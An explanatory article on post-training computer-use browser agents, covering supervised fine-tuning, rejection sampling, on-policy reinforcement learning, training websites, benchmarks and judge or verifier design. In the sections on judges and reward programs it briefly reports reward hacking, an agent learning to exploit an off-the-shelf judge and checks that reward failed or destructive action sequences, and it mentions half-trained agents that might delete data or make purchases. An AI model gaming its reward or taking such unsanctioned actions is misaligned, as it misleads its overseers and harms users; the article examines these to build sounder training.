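# Training computer-use agents after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and on-policy reinforcement learning

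## What a computer-use agent does and what it must learn after pretraining

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a graphical interface by reading the screen and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and it works in a browser or on a desktop until it ends the task or runs out of steps. The agent is built on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers first pretrain this network on a very large amount of text and images, little of which concerns operating software. They then train it to be a usable agent, usually in stages. The model first learns by imitating demonstrations, then by imitating its own successful attempts, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives a reward for those it completes.

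The companies behind the most capable agents mostly keep their training recipes private, so detailed public knowledge comes largely from open projects. A recent one is MolmoWeb 2, a family of browser agents from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced the release on 2 December 2026, with weights and training data for three model sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

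### The loop

Suppose a user wants the cheapest nonstop flight from Seattle to Boston on 12 March, and asks the agent to select it and stop at the page for passenger details. The agent's model receives this instruction and a screenshot of the browser. It writes brief reasoning, often a single sentence such as "The origin field is empty, so I'll fill that first", and then one action, such as a click at a particular point. Software around the model carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This repeats until the model issues an action that ends the attempt or reaches a step limit.

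Some agents also receive the page's underlying code. MolmoWeb agents do not, and *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the first version, gives practical reasons. Page code differs from site to site and can change with a minor update. A text listing of everything on a page can also take tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), whereas a screenshot is compact. The drawback is that the model has to find and read everything in the image.

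Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026), a Japanese summary of Ai2's documentation, sets out the interface of MolmoWeb 2. At each step the model receives the instruction, one current screenshot and a record of its last 30 actions. It returns a thought and one of eight actions:

| Action | What it does | In the flight task |
|---|---|---|
| `left_click` | Clicks a point on the screen | Open the date picker |
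| `type` | Enters text | Enter "Seattle" as the origin |
| `key` | Presses a key | Press Enter to accept a suggested airport |
| `scroll` | Moves the page | See flights further down the list |
| `visit_url` | Opens a web address | Go to a flight search site |
| `history_back` | Returns to the previous page | Leave a flight opened by mistake |
| `wait` | Pauses | Let the results load |
| `terminate` | Ends the attempt | Stop at the passenger details |

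The list of actions is fixed, and the model ignores any new tools described in the prompt. The first MolmoWeb had 13 actions, including hovering, dragging and switching tabs, and Gupta and colleagues found that it struggled with the ones it rarely used. Ai2 also asks users not to give MolmoWeb 2 passwords or payment details, so a sensible booking task ends before the payment page.

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for this loop. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, define the state *s* at each step as the current screen image and the task description. The policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action *a* in that state. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*_T), including any reasoning the model wrote. A rollout is a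 run of the policy in an environment that produces a trajectory. Because the software usually draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, two rollouts of the same flight task can differ. One might fill in the date first, while another opens the wrong calendar month and never returns to the right one.

This definition of the state is a simplification. When the agent moves from one airline's site to another, the first price is no longer on the screen, but the task still depends on it. The record of past actions is included partly to make up for this missing information.

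### What pretraining supplies and what it leaves out

Ai2 built the first MolmoWeb on a model that it had already trained to caption single images and answer questions about them. A model like that can read a form and will probably know that Boston's airport code is BOS, or that the cheapest flight on a page may have a stopover. It can already complete some web tasks. Ai2 built the 9-billion-parameter MolmoWeb 2 on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which, before Ai2 trains it further, completes 70.0% of the tasks in one common web benchmark but only 3.7% of the long tasks in another, according to figures that Local Model Watch reproduces. It probably fails the long tasks mainly for more mundane reasons than a lack of world knowledge.

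One thing the model must learn is the action format. The software that drives the browser can execute only well-formed commands, so a reply that describes in prose where to click has no effect. The first MolmoWeb had to produce a structured record with a thought, an action name and, for a click, two coordinates on a scale from 0 to 100. Even after training, the action did not always match the thought. Gupta and colleagues saw cases where the model's thought was to type some text and press Enter, but its action was only to press Enter, which on a flight search form submits an empty field.

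A computer-use agent must also learn to point accurately. A model may recognise that a page has a "Nonstop" checkbox and still click a little to the left of it. On ScreenSpot v2, a test in which a model reads a description of a screen element and must give its location, the 4-billion-parameter MolmoWeb was right 89.5% of the time. The test is not limited to web pages, so this figure is not a per-click accuracy for browsing, but it suggests that pointing remains a source of error in a trained agent. The agent that generated many of MolmoWeb's demonstrations did not have to point, because it worked from a text listing of the page and picked elements by number. Gupta and colleagues list this difference, along with MolmoWeb's need to read text from pixels, among the likely reasons why MolmoWeb scored lower than that agent.

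An agent also has to keep track of its progress. The first MolmoWeb sometimes used its thoughts as notes, though not reliably. When asked for the top headlines on a news site, for example, it would write them down while scrolling and then use them in its answer. Its history covered ten steps. MolmoWeb 2's history covers 30 actions, which is still too few to compare three airlines if each takes a dozen steps.

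Recovering from mistakes is harder to teach by example, since good demonstrations contain few mistakes. The first MolmoWeb could go back a page or return to the top after a fruitless scroll, but it could also get stuck clicking the same spot repeatedly with no effect. This was partly due to how the software chose actions. The agent completed 61.4% of tasks on the WebVoyager benchmark when it always took the most probable action, and 68.5% when it sampled with some randomness. Randomness plausibly helps because, if a click leaves the screen unchanged, the most probable next action is quite likely to be the same click.

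Finally, the agent must learn when to stop. It can stop too soon, for instance at a list of results that still includes flights with stopovers, or it can find the right flight and keep clicking until it reaches the step limit. Gupta and colleagues set that limit at 100 steps and counted reaching it as a failure. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that agents relying on visual feedback alone are prone to silent or partial failures, for example when the interface is slow to update. The agent must also learn which requests to refuse, and Ai2 included such requests in its practice tasks for MolmoWeb 2, according to WATTBA's *Ai2 deelt het complete recept van een AI-agent die zelf websites bedient* (2026), a Dutch news report.

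### How errors accumulate

Each of these weaknesses may affect only a few steps in a hundred. Over a long task that is enough to do serious damage. If every step is correct with probability *p*, and a task needs *n* correct steps in a row, the chance of completing it is

*P*(success) = *pⁿ*

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 30-step task about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time, and a 90% success rate would require roughly 99.65% per step. Thirty steps is fairly long but not unusual, since the human demonstrations that Ai2 collected for the first MolmoWeb averaged 20.8 steps.

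The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate at every step, and that the agent can't recover from them. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real agents.

If the agent notices and undoes a share *r* of its errors, only the rest are fatal, and the chance of success becomes (1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*))ⁿ, ignoring the few extra steps that repairs take. With *p* still at 97%, repairing half of all errors raises success on the 30-step task from 40% to about 64%. Repairing four fifths raises it to about 83%, which is better than the 99%-accurate agent that never recovers. So an agent can gain as much from learning to notice a wrong date as from learning to click more precisely. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

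The independence assumption also fails, as repeated attempts at the same tasks show. Gupta and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb several times on each task. On WebVoyager, 78.2% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of four attempts succeeded on 94.7% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the four-attempt rate would have been 99.8%. On Online-Mind2Web, a harder benchmark, the single-attempt rate was 35.3%, and the four-attempt rate was 60.5% rather than the roughly 82% expected under the same assumptions. Failures evidently cluster on particular tasks, so average per-step accuracy is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent completes. An agent that is 99% accurate per step on half its 30-step tasks and 95% accurate on the other half averages 97%, but it completes about 48% of them, compared with 40% for an agent that is 97% accurate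 on every task.

Still, the model succeeds much more often when given four attempts than when given one. This means it can often do a task that it failed on one attempt, perhaps because a single wrong action ruined that attempt. Gupta and colleagues took this as a hint that training a model on its own best attempts, or with reinforcement learning, might make single attempts more reliable.

### The three training stages

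Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the actions in given trajectories. At each step of a demonstration, the model is given what the demonstrator saw, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the demonstrator's action more probable, minimising −Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ). The demonstrator may be a person or a stronger model, known as a teacher; training on a teacher's trajectories is called distillation. SFT is the natural way to teach the action format and the ordinary steps of filling in a flight search. However, a competent demonstrator rarely ends up on the wrong page, so the model sees little of the situations that its own mistakes will create. According to Sumyk and Kosovan, agents trained by imitation usually do well on short tasks but often struggle when they need to explore, recover or verify their work.

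In rejection sampling, the model attempts each task several times, and the developers fine-tune it on the attempts that pass a check. The check may be a verifier (a program that inspects the state of an application) or a judge (a model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task). The training objective can be the same as in SFT, but the trajectories now come from the model itself, so they show the pages it reaches and any wrong turns from which it recovered. If all eight attempts at the Boston flight fail, the task adds no training examples.

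On-policy reinforcement learning updates the model using rewards from attempts made by its current, or very recent, version. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, *J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ)], where τ is a trajectory produced by the current policy and *R* is typically 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts at the same task. The update makes actions more probable if their attempt had a positive advantage and less probable if it had a negative one, so the model also learns from failures. The updated model then produces the next batch. Because the reward usually arrives only at the end of an attempt, it does not directly identify which of, say, 30 clicks caused a failure.

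Developers do not always run all three stages. MolmoWeb 2, for example, went straight from two rounds of SFT on distilled trajectories to reinforcement learning on live websites.

### Work before 2023

Learning from a reward given only at the end of a task was already a problem before today's agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu et al., 2018) studied it on small synthetic web pages and released a benchmark of them, MiniWoB++. Its tasks range from clicking a button to completing a form. The pages are 160 by 210 pixels in the version that *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) uses, and the agent earns a positive reward only if it finishes the task. An agent that clicks at random almost never finishes any but the simplest tasks, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

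Liu and colleagues addressed this by restricting the search. They derived workflows from demonstrations, which are rough outlines of the kinds of action to try at each step. A simple policy limited to these workflows was too crude to use as the final agent, but it earned rewards often enough for a separate neural network to learn from its successes. The method beat imitation followed by reinforcement learning by an average of 42 percentage points.

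OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) moved from toy pages to real questions. It gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser to look up answers, and compared imitation, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection, where the model produces several answers and a second model picks one. Imitation plus best-of-*n* selection worked best. Best-of-*n* selection happens when the system answers a question and doesn't change the model's weights, whereas rejection sampling trains the model on the selected attempts.

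*A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (Humphreys et al., 2022) applied imitation followed by reinforcement learning to MiniWoB++, a combination that had done much worse there in 2018. This time it reached the human average across the suite, and the paper concluded that the earlier work had mainly lacked enough human demonstrations. This suggests that elaborate exploration methods matter less once the starting policy can succeed fairly often by itself, an idea that current training recipes also rely on.

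### The benchmarks

Current agents work on full-sized sites and applications, and benchmarks test them there. Seven benchmarks provide most of the evidence on what each training stage achieves. On live websites, a judge typically decides whether an attempt succeeded, while WebArena and OSWorld mainly use programs to check.

- WebVoyager: everyday tasks on 15 well-known live websites.
- Online-Mind2Web: ordinary web chores across a much wider range of live sites.
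- DeepShop: shopping requests that combine several conditions, such as a product's features, price and customer rating.
- WebTailBench: live-web tasks of kinds that other benchmarks cover thinly, such as comparison shopping and multi-item shopping lists.
- Odysseys: long browser tasks, including ones that span several websites.
- WebArena: tasks on self-hosted working copies of typical sites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository.
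- OSWorld: tasks in real desktop applications running on a virtual machine, and the only desktop benchmark of the seven.

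## Preparing tasks, websites and success checks

Before training starts, a builder needs tasks, websites or applications to do them in, and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded, because every later stage uses them. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small browser agent on live websites. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge, both to select successful demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and to assign rewards in reinforcement learning. If such a judge tends to overlook wrong dates in flight searches, the agent first learns to imitate those mistakes and then is rewarded for them.

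### Live websites, copies and mock sites

Training on live websites gives the agent the same pages its users will need, and developers don't have to build any sites. But many sites block automated visitors, and most change over time. *WebHarbor* (2026), a paper on copying websites for agents to train on, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks and that site changes had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks out of date. Training makes blocking worse because it sends many requests from the same servers. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) saw the share of blocked attempts rise during training and kept a running list of sites to avoid. Blocking also corrupts the reward unless the software recognises it, because a blocked agent gets zero even if it did everything right.

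A builder can't reset a live site either. If one attempt puts a shirt in the basket, it will still be there when the next attempt starts on the same account. Some actions also have real consequences. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that a half-trained agent might delete data or buy something for $5,000. Live tasks therefore mostly involve looking things up without logging in.

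The lab trains its agents in "gyms", which are sandboxed imitations of real web workflows. It wants a gym to have realistic pages, room to explore, plenty of varied data, correct success checks and infrastructure that doesn't time out or reset unpredictably. Room to explore matters because an agent trained on a site where only the right buttons work will learn a single path and then fail on a real site. The lab publishes no measurements of this effect, but WebHarbor's pilot study suggests that realistic sites are easy to get wrong. Of 26 copied sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as unresponsive buttons, and 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions.

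WebHarbor now has copies of 153 real sites, with 3,518 tasks. The builders start from tasks and reproduce only the pages, data and functions that these need, along with plausible wrong choices, because copying all of a site like Amazon would be impractical. Coding agents write each site, volunteers try the tasks on it and report what is broken, and the coding agents fix it. Each site goes through two or three rounds of review at one to two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole collection. About a third of the tasks require a login, and about a third change saved data, for example by making a booking.

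Mock sites take less work to build because they imitate what an application does without reproducing much of its content. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 94 of them, called CUA-Gym-Hub. One agent planned the application, another wrote it, and a third tried every control and reported discrepancies. A builder can load any starting data into such a site, so the same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) stored the network responses of real pages and replayed them, so that the pages stay fixed but still respond to the agent. They also added synthetic sites written by a language model.

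| | Live sites | Copies (WebHarbor) | Mock sites (CUA-Gym-Hub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Complete | Close, but with simplified maps and live data | Main functions, few images |
| Drift | Frequent | None | None |
| Blocking | Common | None | None |
| Logins | Risky with real accounts | Included | Not simulated |
| Resets | Not possible | About 7 seconds | Separate for each session |
| Purchases, deletions | Real | Harmless | Harmless |

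The most important question is whether skills learned on copies of websites carry over to other sites. *WebHarbor* tested this with the same fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues had used as the starting point for training on live sites. It used the same algorithm and GPT-4.1 reward but trained the model on copies. The resulting agent scored 81.2% on WebVoyager, whose sites were not among the training copies, and 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 74.1% and 67.0% for the live-trained agent.

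Those live scores are not strictly comparable, because the WebHarbor figures exclude attempts spoiled by CAPTCHAs and similar obstacles, while the others are official rates. WebArena runs on the tester's own machines, which allows a cleaner comparison. On 226 of its tasks, the copy-trained agent scored 28.8%, the live-trained agent 20.4%, and the model both started from 26.1%. So for this one small model, training on copies worked at least as well as training on the live web, though the gain over the starting model was modest.

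### How CUA-Gym generates tasks with their checks

A website also needs tasks with success checks, and an expert can spend hours writing one task and its check. CUA-Gym automates this by generating the task, its starting state and its reward program together. For example, a task might be to highlight every cell in a spreadsheet's revenue column that is below the column average.

1. The system writes the instruction, along with a list of the files and data that it requires. It works through a tree of each application's features, so that the tasks also cover rarely used functions.
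2. A coordinating agent, the orchestrator, starts two virtual machines. A coding agent called the generator writes one script that sets up the unformatted spreadsheet on the first machine, and another that produces the correctly highlighted version on the second.
3. A separate coding agent, the discriminator, writes the reward program. This program breaks the task into parts and returns a score between 0 and 1.
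4. The orchestrator accepts the task if both scripts run without errors, the reward program gives the finished state exactly 1 and the starting state exactly 0, and the program contains no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points merely because a file exists. Otherwise the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds.

An information barrier keeps the discriminator from reading the generator's scripts and files. Without it, the reward program tends to check how the generator produced the finished state instead of whether the task is done. In the spreadsheet example, the generator's script might create a formatting rule for cells B2 to B40 with one particular shade of red. A discriminator that had read the script could write a check for exactly that rule, which would reject an agent that picked out the right cells and coloured them by hand. The barrier can't remove this problem entirely,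 since the discriminator can still inspect the finished state and copy incidental details from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks may also be too loose.

A reward program that passes these tests is right about two states, but agents will produce many others, such as one with the right formatting in the wrong column. CUA-Gym therefore filters the tasks further. Several language models vote on whether each task is clear and feasible, and then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it. The reward program and a judge both score these attempts, and tasks on which the two persistently disagree go back for repair. The filter removed about 4,400 tasks, or 12%, leaving 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (the 94 mock sites and 16 desktop applications).

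Wang and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on about 10,900 of these tasks, after fine-tuning them on 3,578 of Claude's successful attempts. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the 35-billion-parameter model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the 397-billion-parameter one from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains were smaller on WebArena, whose sites were not among the mock sites. The smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger one from 54.0% to 56.0%. Since the largest training runs used only one random seed, the two-point gain could well be noise. The desktop gains may have been larger because the training tasks include desktop applications that OSWorld also tests.

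In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more data. They compared three fine-tuning runs of the smaller model, using 3,000 of Claude's attempts from ten mock sites, 3,000 from 80 sites, and 6,000 from 80 sites. Spreading the same number of attempts over more sites helped a little, and doubling the number of attempts helped substantially more. They conclude that volume can't substitute for variety, but they didn't test 6,000 attempts from ten sites, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

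Another limitation of CUA-Gym's reward programs is that they check only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

### WebGym and the choice of tasks

WebGym has a very large number of tasks on live websites and uses a judge to check them. Bai and colleagues merged ten existing task collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each task. Each rubric lists, in groups, the facts that a successful attempt must establish, and the number of facts defines the task's difficulty. For example, one task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner. Its rubric has two facts about which concerts qualify, three about the pianist and four about the concert itself, so the task's difficulty is 9.

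GPT-4o then writes easier tasks from subsets of the groups. Each subset must include at least one group with three or more facts. The piano task yields five such tasks. This procedure produced 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 sites. Bai and colleagues set aside another 1,167 tasks for testing, each on a different site that never appears in training.

The number of facts in a task's rubric is a crude measure of difficulty. One task asks how much food a royalcanin.pl page recommends for an adult British Shorthair cat with a given target weight and activity level. Four of the five facts in its rubric restate the question, so the task counts as medium even though it probably needs only one lookup. Still, the measure has some relation to effort, since attempts averaged 7.8 steps on easy tasks, 9.9 on medium ones and 11.9 on hard ones.

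The collection allowed Bai and colleagues to test which tasks are worth training on. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which began at 26.2% on the unseen sites, with a simple form of reinforcement learning that learns only from successful attempts:

| Training tasks | Easy : medium : hard | Peak success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed | 2 : 5 : 3 | 31.0% |
| All subject areas | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
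| Medium tasks only | 0 : 1 : 0 | 35.0% |
| Easy tasks only | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Uniform sample | 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |
| Uniform sample, shorter step limits | 25 : 5 : 1 | 42.9% |

Removing half of the subject areas lowered the agent's score by 3.5 points. Around 150,000 tasks remained, and training used only about 36,000 attempts, so the agent had not run out of new tasks. It presumably did worse because the tasks were less varied.

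More surprisingly, training on easy tasks alone worked better than training on a mix weighted towards harder ones. About 80% of WebGym's tasks are easy, and they cover far more sites. The agent trained on the harder mix repeated the scarcer hard tasks many times, and its test score began to fall after about 36,000 attempts. Bai and colleagues suggest that easy tasks may not have this advantage with algorithms that also learn from failures. Most of the figures come from a single run, and each is the highest score on the test tasks during training, which inflates them all. The gap between easy tasks only and the uniform sample is too small to mean much.

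The largest single gain in WebGym came from cutting the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30, probably because the agent no longer learned from attempts that succeeded only after long wandering. But limits can also be too short. When Yang and colleagues allowed only ten steps on every task, their agent scored 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 57.3% on DeepShop, compared with 65.0% and 63.3% with 15 steps. They got their best results by training with a limit of 15 steps first and then 30. WebGym's ten-step limit applied only to easy tasks, so both findings are consistent with the best limit being slightly higher than a competent attempt needs.

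Training a computer-use agent probably doesn't require hundreds of thousands of tasks. Yang and colleagues started with WebGym's collection and removed tasks that overlapped with benchmarks, were derived from other tasks, used unstable sites or were near-duplicates. They kept about 2,200 for reinforcement learning, and their agent still improved a great deal.

Tasks also need specific wording. Amazon AGI Lab gives "Buy a shirt" as an example of a poor task because it is vague. "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" requires the agent to search, filter and compare, and provides definite criteria for the success check. The lab also tracks how often the agent completes each task and favours tasks with a success rate of roughly 30% to 70%, since the agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes.

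### Verifiers and judges

A verifier reads an application's data directly, so it can confirm that a booking exists without interpreting screenshots. It is also fast, with WebHarbor's verifiers taking about four seconds. Its main weakness is rigidity, because a program can't list every valid way to complete an open-ended task (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *SeekJudge*). Each verifier also needs code specific to its application, which an update can break, and its stored answers go out of date, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive.

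*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared both kinds of check with expert verdicts on web tasks. The benchmarks' own programs counted only 55.9% of true successes as successes. None of the judges had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the attempts each one accepted were failures.

Judges have improved since then. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human verdicts on 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks and 106 at Online-Mind2Web tasks, all by Microsoft's Fara-7B agent. The best was the paper's own judge, called the Universal Verifier.

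| Judge | Failures accepted, WebTailBench | Failures accepted, Online-Mind2Web | Successes rejected, WebTailBench | Successes rejected, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier writes a rubric from the task alone, so it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately. It accepted 1% of failed attempts on the WebTailBench set and 8% on Online-Mind2Web. The 8% is a better guide to how it will do on new tasks, because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on the WebTailBench set. Giving WebVoyager's judge a newer model, GPT-5.2, was not enough to match the verifier. On the WebTailBench set, the change cut the share of failures the judge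 accepted from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%.

Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. On Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier's agreement with human verdicts was 0.58 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. When they read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Most had apparently missed something, though some may have deferred to the verifier. People can also disagree about what counts as success. If a login wall stops an agent just before it can add the right product to the basket, the Universal Verifier gives full marks for the process and none for the outcome, and a builder has to decide which to reward.

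Rubrics make other judges stricter as well. When Bai and colleagues compared WebGym's judge with human judgments on 80 attempts, rubrics raised precision for all three models they tried, but GPT-4o in particular rejected more true successes. In one task, the agent had to find which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups but gave only general reasons. The judge accepted this answer when given only the task, but rejected it when also given the rubric. The human annotator rejected it too.

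Wan and colleagues tested whether a judge can replace a verifier as the source of reward on OSWorld desktop tasks. Their SeekJudge turns an attempt into a written timeline, then inspects individual screenshots to settle doubtful points. Agents trained on its scores scored 3.3 percentage points higher on test tasks than agents trained on OSWorld's own verifiers, with a standard error of 1.15 points, even though those verifiers also did the final scoring. Two other judges did worse than the verifiers on average. Each experiment used only 12 to 24 training and test tasks per application area. SeekJudge also gives graded scores and rates individual steps, so its advantage may come from a more informative reward as much as from more accurate verdicts.

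Using a model to judge attempts also costs money. A typical training run by Yang and colleagues needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545 in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter replacement that agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 attempts. This figure doesn't directly measure agreement with people, so the replacement may share many of GPT-4.1's mistakes. The replacement worked as a source of reward in training, whereas the agent learned to exploit an off-the-shelf judge of the same size.

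### How false acceptances add up

A judge's error rates don't directly tell a builder how many of the accepted attempts are really failures. That also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true successes and 10% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 300 of 1,000 attempts. The judge accepts 270 of the successes and 70 of the 700 failures, so about 21% of the accepted attempts are failures. If the agent succeeds in only 50 of the 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 45 successes and 95 failures, and about 68% of the accepted attempts are failures. In general, if *s* is the agent's true success rate, *q* the share of successes that the judge accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts,

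share of failures among accepted attempts = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *qs*)

These error rates are realistic for a good judge. The two results would be 21% and 69% with the Universal Verifier's error rates on Online-Mind2Web, and 61% and 93% with those of WebVoyager's judge.

So the hardest tasks, where a builder most wants extra successes, produce the least reliable data. Making more attempts per task doesn't solve this. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task it can't do, the judge in the example has a 57% chance of accepting at least one, assuming its errors are independent. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty helps. As the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, Amazon AGI Lab's range, the share of failures among accepted attempts falls from 21% to under 5%.

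A stricter judge is usually worth the successes that it throws away. Sumyk and Kosovan note that false rejections mainly slow learning down, whereas false acceptances reinforce the wrong behaviour. They also propose correcting the reward for the judge's known error rates. If the judge's verdict *v* is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, the corrected reward is

*r* = (*v* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*)

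For the judge in the example, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. On average, true successes then get 1 and failures get 0, which are the correct rewards. On three desktop benchmarks, training with this correction raised success rates by an average of 5.1 points over training on the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

The correction probably won't help with every training method, because for fixed error rates it only shifts and rescales the rewards. Yang and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the average reward of attempts at the same task and divides by the spread of those rewards, which would cancel both changes. The correction also doesn't help with rejection sampling, because the same attempts pass the check with or without it.

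When the agent rarely succeeds, the builder needs a stricter check or a second one. If two judges like the one in the example made independent errors, requiring both to accept an attempt would cut the share of failures among accepted attempts from 68% to 19% when the agent succeeds 5% of the time. But two models that look at the same screenshots will often make the same mistake, so it is probably better to pair a judge with a verifier where the site allows it.

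## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Once a developer has tasks, sites and success checks, it can start supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from people or a teacher model. This stage can produce a fairly capable agent without any other training. Ai2's first MolmoWeb and Microsoft's Fara models, which are among the best-documented browser agents, received no reinforcement learning from their developers.

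### From a trajectory to training examples

A demonstration with 20 steps contains 20 decisions, and each becomes one training example. The input is what the agent would have had at that step, and the target is the demonstrator's thought and action. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, train their model to predict

*P*(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ | *q*₀, {*o*₀, *r*₀, *a*₀}, …, {*o*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁}, *o*ₜ)

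where *q*₀ is the instruction, *o* a screenshot, *r* a thought and *a* an action.

Recordings of people using computers have to be processed before training, because a few minutes of use can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project on desktop agents, uses rules to merge these into clicks, typed strings and keyboard shortcuts, then pairs each action with a screenshot taken just before it. For a click, the screenshot comes from before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the right button, and the model would learn to click wherever the pointer is. Some teacher models choose page elements by number, but the student has to give screen coordinates. For Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues therefore replaced each element's number with the coordinates of its centre.

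The history in each example should match the history the agent will see in use. Screenshots take up thousands of tokens, so developers usually keep only a few. In OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues compared one, three and five screenshots. Three were much better than one, while five added little and used another 3,000 tokens. The Fara models also use three, along with the text of all earlier thoughts and actions. Of that text, OpenCUA keeps only the actions, because adding the thoughts didn't help.

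The invented example below is for the fifth step of the Seattle-to-Boston flight task and uses the format that *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes. The real input would also list the available actions and give the current web address with each screenshot.

| Part | Content | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find the cheapest nonstop flight from Seattle to Boston on 12 March, select it and stop at the page for passenger details. | No |
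| Step 1, text only | I need a flight search site. `visit_url("google.com/travel/flights")` | No |
| Step 2, text only | The origin field is empty, so I'll click it. `left_click(310, 342)` | No |
| Step 3, screenshot | Search form with the cursor in the origin field | No |
| Step 3, response | The origin field is active. I'll type the city. `type("Seattle")` | Yes |
| Step 4, screenshot | Suggested airports, with Seattle–Tacoma at the top | No |
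| Step 4, response | The first suggestion is right, so I'll accept it. `key("Enter")` | Yes |
| Step 5, screenshot | Origin filled in, destination empty | No |
| Step 5, response | Next is the destination. I'll click that field. `left_click(655, 342)` | Yes |

The loss covers only thoughts and actions, since the model doesn't need to predict instructions or screenshots. It also skips steps 1 and 2, whose screenshots are no longer in the input, because the model would otherwise learn to choose actions without the page they apply to. In the example for step 6, the screenshot for step 3 is also missing.

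For an input *x* and a target *y* made up of |*y*| tokens, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web agents that learn from a teacher, gives the loss as

*L*(θ) = −E[(1/|*y*|) Σᵢ log π_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)]

Supervised fine-tuning applies the basic imitation loss to each token with equal weight. If a thought has 40 tokens and the action has 10, the thought accounts for 80% of the terms in the loss. But one wrong digit in a coordinate can make the step fail, while a different word in the thought usually does no harm.

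### Where demonstrations come from

Developers have three main sources:

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | High, since a person has to do every step | Anything a person can use, including professional software and accounts | Detours and stray clicks |
| Teacher model on live sites | About $1 per trajectory | A great many sites, but mostly short tasks without logins | Loops, invented facts, failures that the check missed |
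| Human recordings enriched by a model | The recording plus model calls | Same as human recordings | Fewer mistakes in the targets, but the model has to guess the person's reasons |

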